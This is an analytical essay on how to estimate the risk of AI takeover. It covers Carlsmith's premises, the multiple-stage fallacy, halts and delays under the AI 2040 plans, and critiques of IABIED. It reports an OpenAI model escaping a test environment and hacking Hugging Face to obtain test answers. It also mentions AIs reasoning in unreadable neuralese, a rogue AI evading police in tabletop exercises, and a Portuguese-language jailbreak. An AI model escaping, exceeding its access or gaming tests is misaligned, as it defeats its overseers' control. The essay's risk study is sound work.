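The recomputed figures are not quite values of P(D | B), for three reasons. First, "extremely powerful" means powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival, and Cappelen and colleagues think millions of AIs at roughly human level might qualify. Second, they count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of human autonomy as catastrophes, but not political control by AIs that leave people to run their own lives. Third, and most importantly, their alignment story allows for any method of building AI, present or future, over a few thousand years,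 so their conditional risk is an average over B and C. The invented pessimist above, who puts the risk at 95% in B and 40% in C, has an average risk of only 79% given superintelligence of either sort. A low figure for the danger of "superintelligence" may therefore come from someone who accepts the conditional claim and expects better methods. The long period also makes a cultural plateau much harder to achieve, since a ban that lasted a century and then collapsed would not count.

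### Carlsmith's six premises

An older and more influential decomposition comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These are AIs that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six premises about the world by 2070, each on the supposition that the ones before it are true:

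1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until AIs have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity: 40%.
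6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had: 95%.

The probabilities of the six premises multiply to about 5%. The two premises about feasibility and incentives have a joint probability of 52%, which leaves a 48% chance that APS systems are infeasible or that nobody has a strong incentive to build them. The other four probabilities multiply to 9.9%, so Carlsmith's estimate of the risk if APS systems are built was about 10%, twice the overall estimate. This is an approximation, because people might not build APS systems despite strong incentives, or might build one out of curiosity even without strong incentives. But Carlsmith expected that in the latter case, people would use other kinds of AI for nearly all tasks.

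In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Expecting AI to arrive sooner could hardly explain the whole increase, since even complete certainty about feasibility and incentives would raise the product only to 9.9%. He had probably become more worried about what happens after AI arrives. In written replies to a critic, published in November 2021, he had already said he was thinking of revising the fifth premise, because a world in which AIs do a trillion dollars of damage might be quite close to one in which they take over. The original numbers were also uncertain, and Carlsmith reported that low and high guesses for the premises gave products from about 1% to about 40%.

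Even the 10% is not Carlsmith's value for P(D | B), because it covers any method available by 2070 and an APS system does not have to beat humans at nearly everything. It also counts some halts as survival. Carlsmith doubted the trillion-dollar premise partly because smaller accidents might come first and prompt people to act. He also thought the world might respond effectively after a disaster of that size. If people stop at that point, nobody builds superintelligence, and the future belongs in branch N. Carlsmith's risk given superintelligence should therefore be higher than 10%, but the report gives no way to calculate how much higher. Setting both the trillion-dollar premise and the disempowerment premise to 100% gives 38%. The figure stays that low because Carlsmith is 60% confident that safe systems would not be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive.

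Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. It has three premises: APS systems become feasible by 2070, safe ones are much harder to build than attractive dangerous ones, and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's figures were 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

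The last two premises alone come to 7% for Carlsmith and 90% for Soares. Soares is one of the best-known pessimists, but his overall estimate was 77%, which he thought somewhat too low, because he allowed for delay. He explained that most of the remaining chance of survival came from the possibility that "we have more time than I expect". Futures in which APS systems are not feasible by 2070 account for 15 points of that 23% chance.

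### Does multiplying many steps bias the answer?

Soares also objected to Carlsmith's method. If someone divides an argument into n steps and tries to look reasonably uncertain by giving each one a probability near 50%, the result will be close to 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the argument is about. Three steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps. The moderate optimist in *AI Survival Stories* fits this pattern exactly, giving each of the four stories a 50% chance and arriving at 1 in 2⁴, or 6.25%.

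Yudkowsky named this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The standard example is from 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. According to Yudkowsky, whom Harms quotes, people make this mistake because they don't change their minds enough after supposing that the earlier steps have happened, forget other routes to the same result, and prefer middling probabilities.

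Failing to take earlier steps into account can cause a very large error, as an invented example shows. Suppose a catastrophe needs four things to go wrong, and we are equally likely to live in a fragile world or a robust one. Each thing independently has a 95% chance of going wrong in a fragile world and a 5% chance in a robust one. If we don't know which world we live in, each has a 50% chance of going wrong, and multiplying the four chances gives 6%. The right answer is 41%, because there is a 50% chance that the world is fragile, and in a fragile world there is an 81% chance that all four things go wrong. The correct estimates are 50% for the first step and about 90% for the second, since the first failure is strong evidence of a fragile world. Trump's nomination was similar, because a candidate who had cleared three hurdles was probably the sort who would clear all six.

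The main reply is that the multiplication itself is not a fallacy. The equation

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

is true for any three events, so an error must come from the numbers people put into it. Carlsmith had listed the dangers in the report, and answered Soares that some arguments really do need many things to be true. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you ought to multiply. Squeezing an argument into one step can hide how much it assumes. Carlsmith also doubted that all the steps share a common cause, because how hard alignment is seems to have little to do with when AI arrives or how well people respond.

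Carlsmith checked his estimate in two ways. The three-premise version gave the same 5%, but he admitted this was weak evidence because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also rephrased the premises as reasons for hope and reached a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replied that this was the same calculation in other words, since humanity still survived if any one premise failed. A proper check would make survival depend on several conditions all holding. In Soares's illustration, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but answered that we might survive even if some of the three conditions failed, which seems right. But Soares's example shows that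 equally cautious-looking numbers can produce a high risk or a low one, depending on whether survival or catastrophe is the outcome that requires several conditions.

In a more extreme case from Harms, humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. If someone gives each year a 99% chance of survival because that sounds reasonable, the risk of extinction over the century is 63%. Splitting a question into many steps can therefore raise an estimate as well as lower it. An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, classifies Carlsmith's model as conjunctive, because catastrophe requires all six conditions, and a 2022 model by Soares as disjunctive, because any one of several conditions is enough. Real estimates need both kinds of reasoning. Carlsmith called the product of his six premises a lower bound, since a catastrophe could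 happen without all of them, and would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The three-branch formula covers every route because it adds up the risk in every branch, but anyone using it still has to estimate P(D | B).

There is a little evidence about the size of the bias. Soares also went through the six-premise version, choosing numbers quickly, and got 69% instead of 77%. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* reports a larger test. It asked 42 people interested in AI risk about each step of a similar argument, supposing that human-level AI is invented, and also asked them directly for the probability of catastrophe. The direct answers averaged 23.2%, and the steps multiplied to 18.7%. Among the 14 respondents who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Going step by step lowered the estimate by about a fifth to a quarter. Part of that gap may come from multiplying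 the group's average answers to each question. If the same people are worried at every step, the average of their individual products would be higher. But the respondents gave both kinds of answer in one sitting and may have tried to make them agree, which would hide some of the bias.

A bias of this size would matter for a moderate who builds up a conditional risk from many small steps, and Harms raises this objection to a five-stage estimate of 2.6% by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. But it is far too small to explain the gap between Soares's 77% and Carlsmith's 5%, which comes mostly from their disagreement about how hard it is to build safe AI and how likely a failure is to become a takeover. The objection also doesn't justify near-certainty of catastrophe overall. As Carlsmith told Soares, the argument has at least two separate stages, because AI has to arrive and we then have to die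 as a result. The ceiling on overall estimates depends only on those two stages.

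## How likely halts, delays and changes of method are

The probabilities of a halt, a long delay and a change of method depend on what governments will agree to, how hard the engineering is, and what researchers learn.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has made the most detailed public attempt at such forecasts. Its first scenario, *AI 2027*, describes a race between the United States and China that ends in disaster. Its second, *AI 2040*, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can slow superintelligence but cannot prevent it.

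### Halts

MIRI wants a treaty under which governments would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could result in superintelligence, according to Kraus (2025) in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Shlegeris notes in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that Yudkowsky and Soares would ban or restrict clusters of perhaps as few as eight chips. A limit that low makes sense if better algorithms will eventually do with a few chips what now takes many thousands. MIRI's governance researchers also want governments to build an "off switch" in advance, so that they can monitor AI development and enforce restrictions on it when leaders decide they want a halt. The researchers concede that the political will for a treaty doesn't exist yet.

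*AI 2040* contains a similar halt, called Plan S. A new US president proposes a worldwide moratorium and China accepts. Existing models keep running, but large training runs stop and research into better algorithms becomes illegal. *AI 2040* treats this plan sympathetically but recommends another, Plan A, in which the two countries declare their chips in 2029, pause training and inspect each other's data centers. AI then advances slowly to the level of top human experts, stops there in 2035 while researchers work on alignment, and moves on toward superintelligence in 2040. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario, reports that the authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a long interview with Kokotajlo from July 2026, gives 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it", and the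 looser wording may explain the higher range. Plan S has no separate estimate.

A company could also stop on its own, but that has become less likely. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Pausing alone sets a company back and may achieve little. In *AI 2040*, for example, a leading developer grudgingly pauses, its competitors catch up, and it starts again. Meanwhile, support for a collective slowdown has grown inside the industry. Hamamoto lists an open letter from late July 2026 in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. These positions are consistent, because a company that refuses to stop alone may still welcome a rule that also binds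 its rivals.

Many people think a halt is politically infeasible. MacAskill considers the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose extremely unlikely, and worries that stopping the leading developers would let others catch up. A commenter under Shlegeris's review asks how anyone could catch up if nobody is allowed to train. A deal also needs terms that both governments would accept. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, discusses the objection that China might agree to equality with the United States but never to permanent second place, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. If so, there may be no such terms. Mowshowitz agrees that a deal would be difficult at best, but thinks that both sides would have much to gain and that such agreements often look impossible until they are signed.

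The hopeful case relies on frightening events prompting governments to act. Mowshowitz's main example is Covid. Early in 2020 few people would have predicted lockdowns, vaccine mandates and trillions of dollars in cash payments, but governments adopted all of them once the alternative looked worse. Mowshowitz adds that the US government's response to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington have a good sense of what is politically feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible after AI has changed things. Kraus expects that job losses, deepfake scams or a bioterrorism incident could alarm the public before superintelligence arrives, and that this could lead to regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus objects that assessing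 such a sweeping statement would take another book.

The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Kokotajlo says that in many of them, the presidents let things get out of hand and then reversed course after a specific incident, such as an AI escaping from its data center. They cooperated to shut everything down, but usually too late. These games can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in reality, because the organizers choose the starting point and some of the games were research for *AI 2027*. But they suggest that a single "probability of a halt" should be split into timely and late halts, with only the timely ones counted toward survival, because a halt that governments order after an AI has escaped may not prevent a catastrophe.

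The theory that incidents bring halts has already had one real test. By July 2026 an OpenAI model had used previously unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment and hack a separate company, Hugging Face, in search of the answers to its test. The employees' letter, Amodei's essay and Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee all came within about two months of Kokotajlo's interview, but there was no halt in that time. An incident of that size seems enough to change what people in the industry will say in public. A halt probably requires a worse incident, but the more severe an incident is, the more likely it is to be the catastrophe itself.

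### Delays and deadlines

"Not by 2035" and "never" are easy to confuse when an estimate has a deadline. Let F(T) be the probability that someone builds superintelligence by the year T, and r the probability that it then causes a catastrophe. If we ignore AI catastrophes without superintelligence, the risk from systems built by the deadline is

r × F(T).

A delay of d years changes this to r × F(T − d), which is smaller. For a deadline far enough in the future, however, the two expressions give practically the same probability, because a delay doesn't change whether superintelligence ever arrives. The eventual risk falls only if people use the extra years to reduce r or to decide not to build superintelligence.

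Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 90% chance of arriving eventually, and puts the risk at 70% if it does. A five-year delay then has these effects:

| Risk from superintelligence built | No delay | Delay with no progress on safety | Delay that halves the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 42% | 14% | 7% |
| Ever | 63% | 63% | 31.5% |

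In the middle column, the estimate for 2035 has fallen by two thirds, but the long-run risk is no lower. Anyone comparing two published figures should therefore check their deadlines first. Plan A is an extreme case. With a deadline of 2035, it counts as a future without superintelligence, and its estimated risk looks very low even if the handover to superintelligence in 2040 would kill everyone. With a deadline of 2070, the same plan counts as a future with superintelligence, built after a hoped-for change of method.

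Few careful forecasters expect technical difficulty to cause much delay. Kokotajlo puts about even odds on the full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, and Thomas Larsen, the lead author of *AI 2040*, gave even odds for 2030 when work on the scenario began. According to Hamamoto, the group judged in August 2026 that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. That scenario, published in April 2025, has superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. If events continued at 70–90% of its speed, the 33 months from publication to superintelligence would stretch to between 37 and 47, which puts superintelligence between the spring of 2028 and the spring of 2029. This is a naive extrapolation, and one key trend has become hard to follow. The length of the coding tasks that AIs can complete alone, as measured by the research group METR, had been growing exponentially and then seemed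 to grow even faster, but it is now hard to measure because the best models can do nearly everything in METR's test.

A commenter under Shlegeris's review in September 2025 expected large language models to stall within a few years, before they could do research on their own. A new "AI winter" of at least a couple of decades would follow, because general intelligence is hard and cannot be achieved with simple tricks and huge amounts of computing power. Kokotajlo replies to such views that people have predicted for years that deep learning was about to hit a wall, and that whenever they named a specific obstacle, AI got past it within a couple of years. Kokotajlo thinks the best remaining candidate is that AIs need far more examples than people do to learn a new task. But AI research can supply plenty of examples, since companies can record their staff and run hundreds of thousands of AI agents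 to see which experiments pay off. The commenter's forecast looks considerably weaker at the end of 2026 than when it appeared. A long technical delay is still possible, but I would not expect it to affect a careful estimate much.

Governments could also delay superintelligence without a treaty. Since publishing *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo has come to think the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Hamamoto describes several proposals by Kokotajlo's team, including a temporary pause on improving the most capable models and a rule requiring companies to use, say, 70% of their computing power to serve customers. In the Senate, Kokotajlo cited estimates that the leading companies use around half of their computing power for AI research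 and development, and he suggested cutting that share to about 10%.

Two commenters under *I enjoyed most of IABIED* discussed whether a year or two gained this way is worth much. They were apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research. Their exchange was about lead time, the period a leading developer could spend on safety before rivals forced it to move on. Habryka put the chance of a lead longer than a year at about 25%, so a plan that needs one fails in about three quarters of cases. Greenblatt agreed with the 25% figure.

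They drew different conclusions from it. Greenblatt thought that even if AI advanced at its default speed, with only 5% of the effort going to well-chosen alignment work, the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI might be about 50%. Habryka expected alignment to fail once AIs automated their own development, and had never heard a realistic story of things going well without coordination to hold off "for quite a while". Habryka put the chance that somewhat superhuman AIs would help people coordinate in this way at perhaps 5–15%, and called it a terrible plan to rely on.

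Greenblatt then described a scenario in which the US government and the leading companies gain several additional years, bring AI up to the level of top human experts under tight control, run many experiments to make it trustworthy, and hand the work over to AIs that align their own successors. Habryka answered that this was itself an example of coordinating not to build superintelligence for quite a while. Part of their disagreement had been about whether two years is a long time. Their remaining disagreement is practical. Habryka expects that coordinating a longer pause would be much easier than aligning rapidly improving AIs. Greenblatt suspects that ten years would be much harder to secure than two, and that AIs only somewhat more capable than people might align their successors in the time available.

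Once AIs do the research, calendar years are also a poor measure of how useful a delay is. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs working on alignment at 100 times human speed could solve it in a few years, but he doubts that human researchers alone could do so in ten. A short delay once AIs are doing this work could therefore help more than a long one now, but only if those AIs are trustworthy.

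### Risk at different levels of political will

In a 2025 post, Greenblatt had already organized the problem this way, sorting possible futures into Plans A, B, C and D by how much political will there is to reduce the risk. *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, uses the same letters. In one of its supplements, co-author Eli Lifland estimates what each plan would achieve if people attempted it from early 2029. The table gives Lifland's figures as Hamamoto reports them, converted into risks. The last column shows the range of odds that five of the authors, including Greenblatt, give for each plan happening.

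| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Risk of misaligned takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down by domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead | about 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
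| D: race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but in his estimates the risk depends on more than how much time a plan allows. Plan C takes only about a month longer than Plan D, yet its risk is 15 percentage points lower because the leading company makes a deliberate effort on safety under Plan C. Plan A would allow a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 under Plan D.

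If we take the middle of each range of odds in the table and leave out all other plans, the average risk of takeover is roughly 61%. Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers that risk by about five points. The average combines one person's risk estimates with five people's political forecasts, so it is not anybody's own estimate. But it shows how much an overall estimate can depend on guesses about what governments will do.

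Greenblatt and Kokotajlo agree more about how likely the plans are politically than about how dangerous they would be. Greenblatt gives Plan D a 28% chance of happening and Kokotajlo gives it 30%, but Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover under Plan D at 45% and Kokotajlo puts it at 90%. Plan D therefore adds about 13 percentage points to Greenblatt's overall estimate and 27 to Kokotajlo's. Under Plan C, Greenblatt's risk falls to about 20% and Kokotajlo's only to about 70%. On Greenblatt's estimates, there is good reason to work on modest improvements inside the companies, because they would cut the risk by more than half. On Kokotajlo's, the same improvements would cut it by less than a quarter, which helps to explain why he puts so much effort into an international deal that he considers unlikely.

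### Changes of method

As of 2026, the change researchers most expect is that AIs will do AI research. *AI 2040* describes how quickly this could happen under Plan D. In early 2030, AIs that can do all the coding make software research five times as fast as in 2026. It is 25 times as fast by the middle of that year and between 250 and 2,000 times as fast by the end, and superintelligence arrives in early 2031. On this timetable, techniques would change many times, and people would have hardly any time to understand the changes.

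Kokotajlo expects changes of method to add to the danger. He told 80,000 Hours that making today's kind of model bigger and running more copies is only slightly riskier, while letting AIs invent new kinds of AI could break the methods developers use to align and control them. This is why Plan A favors more computing power over better algorithms. Relying on computing power also lets people reverse progress if necessary by switching off data centers, whereas they could not undo the invention of a better algorithm.

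New architectures could also make AI reasoning harder to read. Many current models work through a problem in ordinary written language before they answer, and developers can check this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. Future designs may instead reason in what researchers call neuralese, long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader, because that is more efficient. Kokotajlo would like developers to be able to use the readable version even if it needs ten times the computing power. They could do so under a slowdown, but a company that did so in a race would fall behind.

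Better interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, is the change that most clearly helps. In Plan A, developers first control AIs they do not trust by having independently trained AIs monitor one another. They then use interpretability and better training data to produce expert-level AIs that are honest in most situations, but not guaranteed to be honest in all. Those AIs do the research that should lead to systems people can understand thoroughly or even prove safe. Alignment becomes a science only in 2038, after eight years of a deal that the scenario's authors consider unlikely. Kokotajlo thinks that a well-executed Plan A would probably solve the problem in time, but he forecasts that we won't solve it in time.

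The three changes should therefore be estimated separately. Automated research and new architectures are quite likely, but in a race they would probably leave developers understanding their systems less. A change of method would be reassuring if it brought the understanding needed to choose an AI's aims, but few people expect that understanding to arrive quickly. *The title is reasonable*, for example, doubts that it will come fast enough. When a researcher expects "new methods", whether that is a reason to lower an estimate depends on which of these changes the researcher has in mind.

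### When a halt fails

A halt removes the immediate danger, but it may not last. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, a member of the *AI 2040* team put the chance that Plan A's deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040 at about 50%. Arms control precedents are mixed. Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2040*, points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Someone who gives a halt a 20% chance but expects half of all halts to collapse into a race before the end date should assign only 10% to futures without superintelligence. The other 10% belongs in the branches where somebody builds it.

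If companies keep building data centers during a halt, they might restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and the race could then be faster than it was before the halt. Plan A proposes to solve this by making the new hardware easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Kokotajlo also sees merit in simply banning new data centers.

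Kokotajlo's team expects Plan S to have its own version of this problem. They think even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so", and because it freezes AI, alignment researchers would have less to work with in the meantime. Supporters of Plan S can answer that the team is too pessimistic about coordination. The team grants that a complete ban is simpler than Plan A and harder for inexpert regulators to get wrong.

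A deal that collapses may still be better than no deal. If half of all Plan A deals fail and each failure is as dangerous as Plan D, the failures alone would contribute 37.5 percentage points of risk, more than the 28% that Lifland gives for the whole plan. A 50% failure rate is consistent with his 28% only if a failed deal usually leaves the world safer than an immediate race, perhaps because researchers made use of the years it lasted.

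A secret project could also evade a halt. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander estimates that inspectors could track about 98.5% of existing chips. The team calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to turn the missing chips into a decisive advantage, and the team member who commented under Mowshowitz's post gave such a project about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. It would have roughly a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. Kokotajlo worries more about a secret project under Plan S, where all other development would have stopped, than under Plan A, where the open projects could stay ahead of it. A new kind of AI that needs much less computing power would make both plans harder to enforce, and Alexander thinks deals of this type stop working once anyone can train dangerous AI on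 a university laboratory's hardware.

Finally, people can lose control to AIs weaker than superintelligence during a halt. Three or four of the tabletop exercises ended with most of the world's data centers shut down, secret government projects still running, and a rogue AI moving between collections of laptops to avoid the police. Plan A's long pause would leave vast numbers of expert-level AIs at work throughout the economy. Mitchell Porter, commenting on Mowshowitz's post, expects people to lose control of that many brilliant agents, however strict the regulation is. A halt at the level of today's AI would avoid most of that danger, so a risk of 2% for futures without superintelligence may be reasonable for Plan S but much too low for Plan A's pause.

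## Whether the conditional claim supports the unqualified one

In his September 2025 review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris is sympathetic to the claim that everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence with techniques like today's. But he finds that Yudkowsky and Soares also frequently state or imply the claim without that qualifier, and he has "a huge problem" with their moving between the two. His main objection is that the pessimists' case against today's methods could be entirely correct and still not apply to the superintelligence that people eventually build, because the world may have changed a great deal by then.

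The *unqualified claim* is the one on the book's cover: if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, whenever and however they build it.

### Two ways to drop the qualifier

Shlegeris describes two arguments that start from the qualified claim and end without the qualifier. The first goes like this:

1. If anyone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die.
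2. Superintelligence will in fact arrive in a world very similar to today's, either because it is coming very soon or because weaker AIs will have little effect before then.
3. Therefore, everyone will die.

The second argument allows for change:

1. If anyone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. Superintelligence might arrive in a very different world. It could be decades away, fairly powerful AI might exist for a long time first, and researchers might have far more experience with it.
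3. These differences do not affect the outcome.
4. Therefore, everyone will die.

The *same-world premise* is the second step of the first argument, and the *no-difference premise* is the third step of the second argument. Shlegeris once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares and understood them to be relying on the same-world premise, which he also relied on until about five years before the review. He now thinks they rely on the no-difference premise, because they take no position on when superintelligence will arrive and don't try to show that weaker AIs will be unimportant. He rejects that premise. He thinks the years before superintelligence will bring many opportunities to reduce the risk, and that most of the effort should go into using them. He also complains that the book hardly discusses the question. He imagines that by the time superintelligence arrives, researchers will already have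 had plenty of practice with AIs whose unintended actions did noticeable harm.

Both arguments, as Shlegeris writes them, end in a forecast. The same-world premise includes the prediction that superintelligence will arrive, but the second argument includes only the possibility that it will, so it also needs the premise that somebody builds it. Without that premise, it supports the unqualified claim at most.

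Shlegeris's first step is also weaker than the book's thesis sentence because he adds "in a world that looked like today's", while Yudkowsky and Soares limit only the techniques and the understanding. Unlike his first step, their sentence covers a company that trains a superintelligence by today's methods in a world with well-guarded biology labs and many AIs that monitor other AIs for signs of trouble. He therefore disagrees partly with the conditional claim itself.

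A little arithmetic shows how much each premise has to contribute. Among the futures in which somebody builds superintelligence, let w be the share in which it arrives by present methods in a world like today's. Let r₁ be the risk of catastrophe in those futures and r₂ the risk in the others. The risk given superintelligence of any kind is then

w × r₁ + (1 − w) × r₂.

The same-world premise means that w is close to 1, and the no-difference premise means that r₂ is about as high as r₁. Suppose r₁ is 98%. If w is 50%, r₂ must be at least 92% for the total to reach 95%. If r₂ is only 40%, w must be about 95%. Someone who puts w at 50% and r₂ at 40% gets a total of 69%, despite being almost certain that today's methods would lead to catastrophe. A pessimist can also reach 95% with weaker versions of both premises, such as a w of 80% and an r₂ of about 83%.

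Shlegeris would have supported a book that made the more modest argument that our survival is uncertain, that none of the reasons for hope is airtight, and that many of them require every company with a dangerous model to take competent precautions. It would also have said that the public should demand that AI developers keep the probability of extinction extremely low, and that developers are not on track to justify confidence in their systems.

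### Insufficient, not irrelevant

What people learn from weaker AIs could help with superintelligence even if the no-difference premise is true. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, writes that the real view is that present work is insufficient, not that it is irrelevant, and he calls the claim that nothing learned from weaker AIs will help a common caricature. In a reply to Clara Collier, another critic of the book, Harms has an imagined Yudkowsky give the same answer and add that people can spend a long time on a problem that is too hard for them without getting anywhere near a solution.

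This confusion is old. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who did early work on training AI with human feedback, once complained that Yudkowsky "often equivocates" between two claims. The first is that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first attempt whose failure would rule out another. The second is that they can't learn anything about alignment before that try. A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes the complaint and thinks it misrepresents Yudkowsky. Another commenter compares it to a conversation in which Alice asks whether they will sell enough paintings this month to pay the rent, and Bob objects that she is downplaying how much selling paintings helps. Selling paintings does help, but Bob hasn't addressed whether they will sell enough.

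Yudkowsky's example in the essay is the Maginot Line. France had learned a lot from the First World War, and in 1929 it began to build fortifications that would have won that war easily. It left gaps, including one at the Ardennes forest, because its generals calculated that a German army would need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, which was long enough to move French troops into position. In 1940 the German army got through quickly under air cover, and France fell. French soldiers could lose many small fights without losing the war, but the country had only one try at the war as a whole.

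Another example is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA designed to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction. Companies that expect to fix a powerful AI after releasing it face the same problem if the fault is in whatever they use to fix it.

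These stories show that people can know a great deal and still fail, but not how often they do. A commenter under the essay points out that Germany also had only one try in 1940, and it won. Another commenter, a former aerospace engineer, gives figures for cubesats, very small satellites that universities often build. Through about 2009, roughly half never made contact after launch or went silent within days, so about half of these mostly inexperienced teams had at least some success. The same commenter puts the chance that a smart but hopelessly naive team would land a space probe on its first attempt at 0.3%. Having one try is compatible with almost any probability of success, so the pessimists' near-certainty has to come from how hard the task is.

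In a reply to Bensinger, MacAskill asked why, if present work is merely insufficient, anyone should be so confident that all work will be, including later work done with the help of nearly human-level AIs and with the time gained by keeping those AIs under control. Whether the work is sufficient depends on how much people will learn and how much they need to know, and Yudkowsky's essay estimates neither. Several commenters on the essay came to the same conclusion. One of them, apparently the alignment researcher Sam Marks, expects work on weaker AIs to change the probability of catastrophe substantially and said the essay had not changed his mind.

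The pessimists' best evidence is the record of safety methods that failed in new conditions. A commenter on Harms's reply quotes a case from the book: in late 2022 companies trained their chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users were still getting around this by asking in Portuguese. Collier answers that many other methods have worked. For example, the early Bing chatbot "Sydney" sent a journalist jealous, angry messages, which was an alarming failure, but overtly hostile behavior of that kind later became very rare. This record is a good reason to expect some safety methods to fail on a superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that all of them will.

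### Too little time and too many developers

A commenter under *I enjoyed most of IABIED* defends the title differently. The commenter argues that Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe alignment is impossible, but that if people can't stop companies from building superintelligence as soon as it is technically possible, it will arrive before the world has changed enough to make the title wrong. This is the same-world premise with the added condition that no halt succeeds. It may be true, but it depends on superintelligence arriving fairly soon. Yudkowsky and Soares don't want their thesis to depend on a date, so they can't rely too heavily on this reply.

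In September 2025 another commenter thought both of Shlegeris's premises looked more plausible than they had four years earlier. AIs had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without much effect on the economy, which suggested very capable AI might arrive in a largely unchanged world. That argument is weaker now that AI writes most of the code at the leading companies.

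A more direct test is to compare the book's own story with what has happened since. Sable, the AI that takes over the world in the story, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. Kraus objects that its developers do no real safety testing, that no meaningful regulation exists, and that intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus thought a world with such a capable AI would be far better prepared. By late 2026 the real world was more alert than the fictional one, as the AI employees' open letter and the reaction to the OpenAI model's escape showed. But nobody had learned how to choose an AI's aims. Awareness of the danger has grown more than understanding of AI, and the pessimists' argument depends mainly on how well people understand AI.

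If AIs take over AI research, they might also go from human level to far beyond it before people can use what they learn along the way. MacAskill's best guess is that fully automating AI research would compress three to five years of progress, at current rates, into one year, and he gives a much larger intelligence explosion a probability of about 10–20%. Christiano put the chance of a very fast takeoff at 30% in 2018. Bensinger recalls that Christiano later said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and that Christiano lost. Even if the chance of a very fast takeoff is 50%, catastrophe is nearly certain overall only if its probability in slower takeoffs is above 90%. Bensinger accepts this consequence, comparing slow progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

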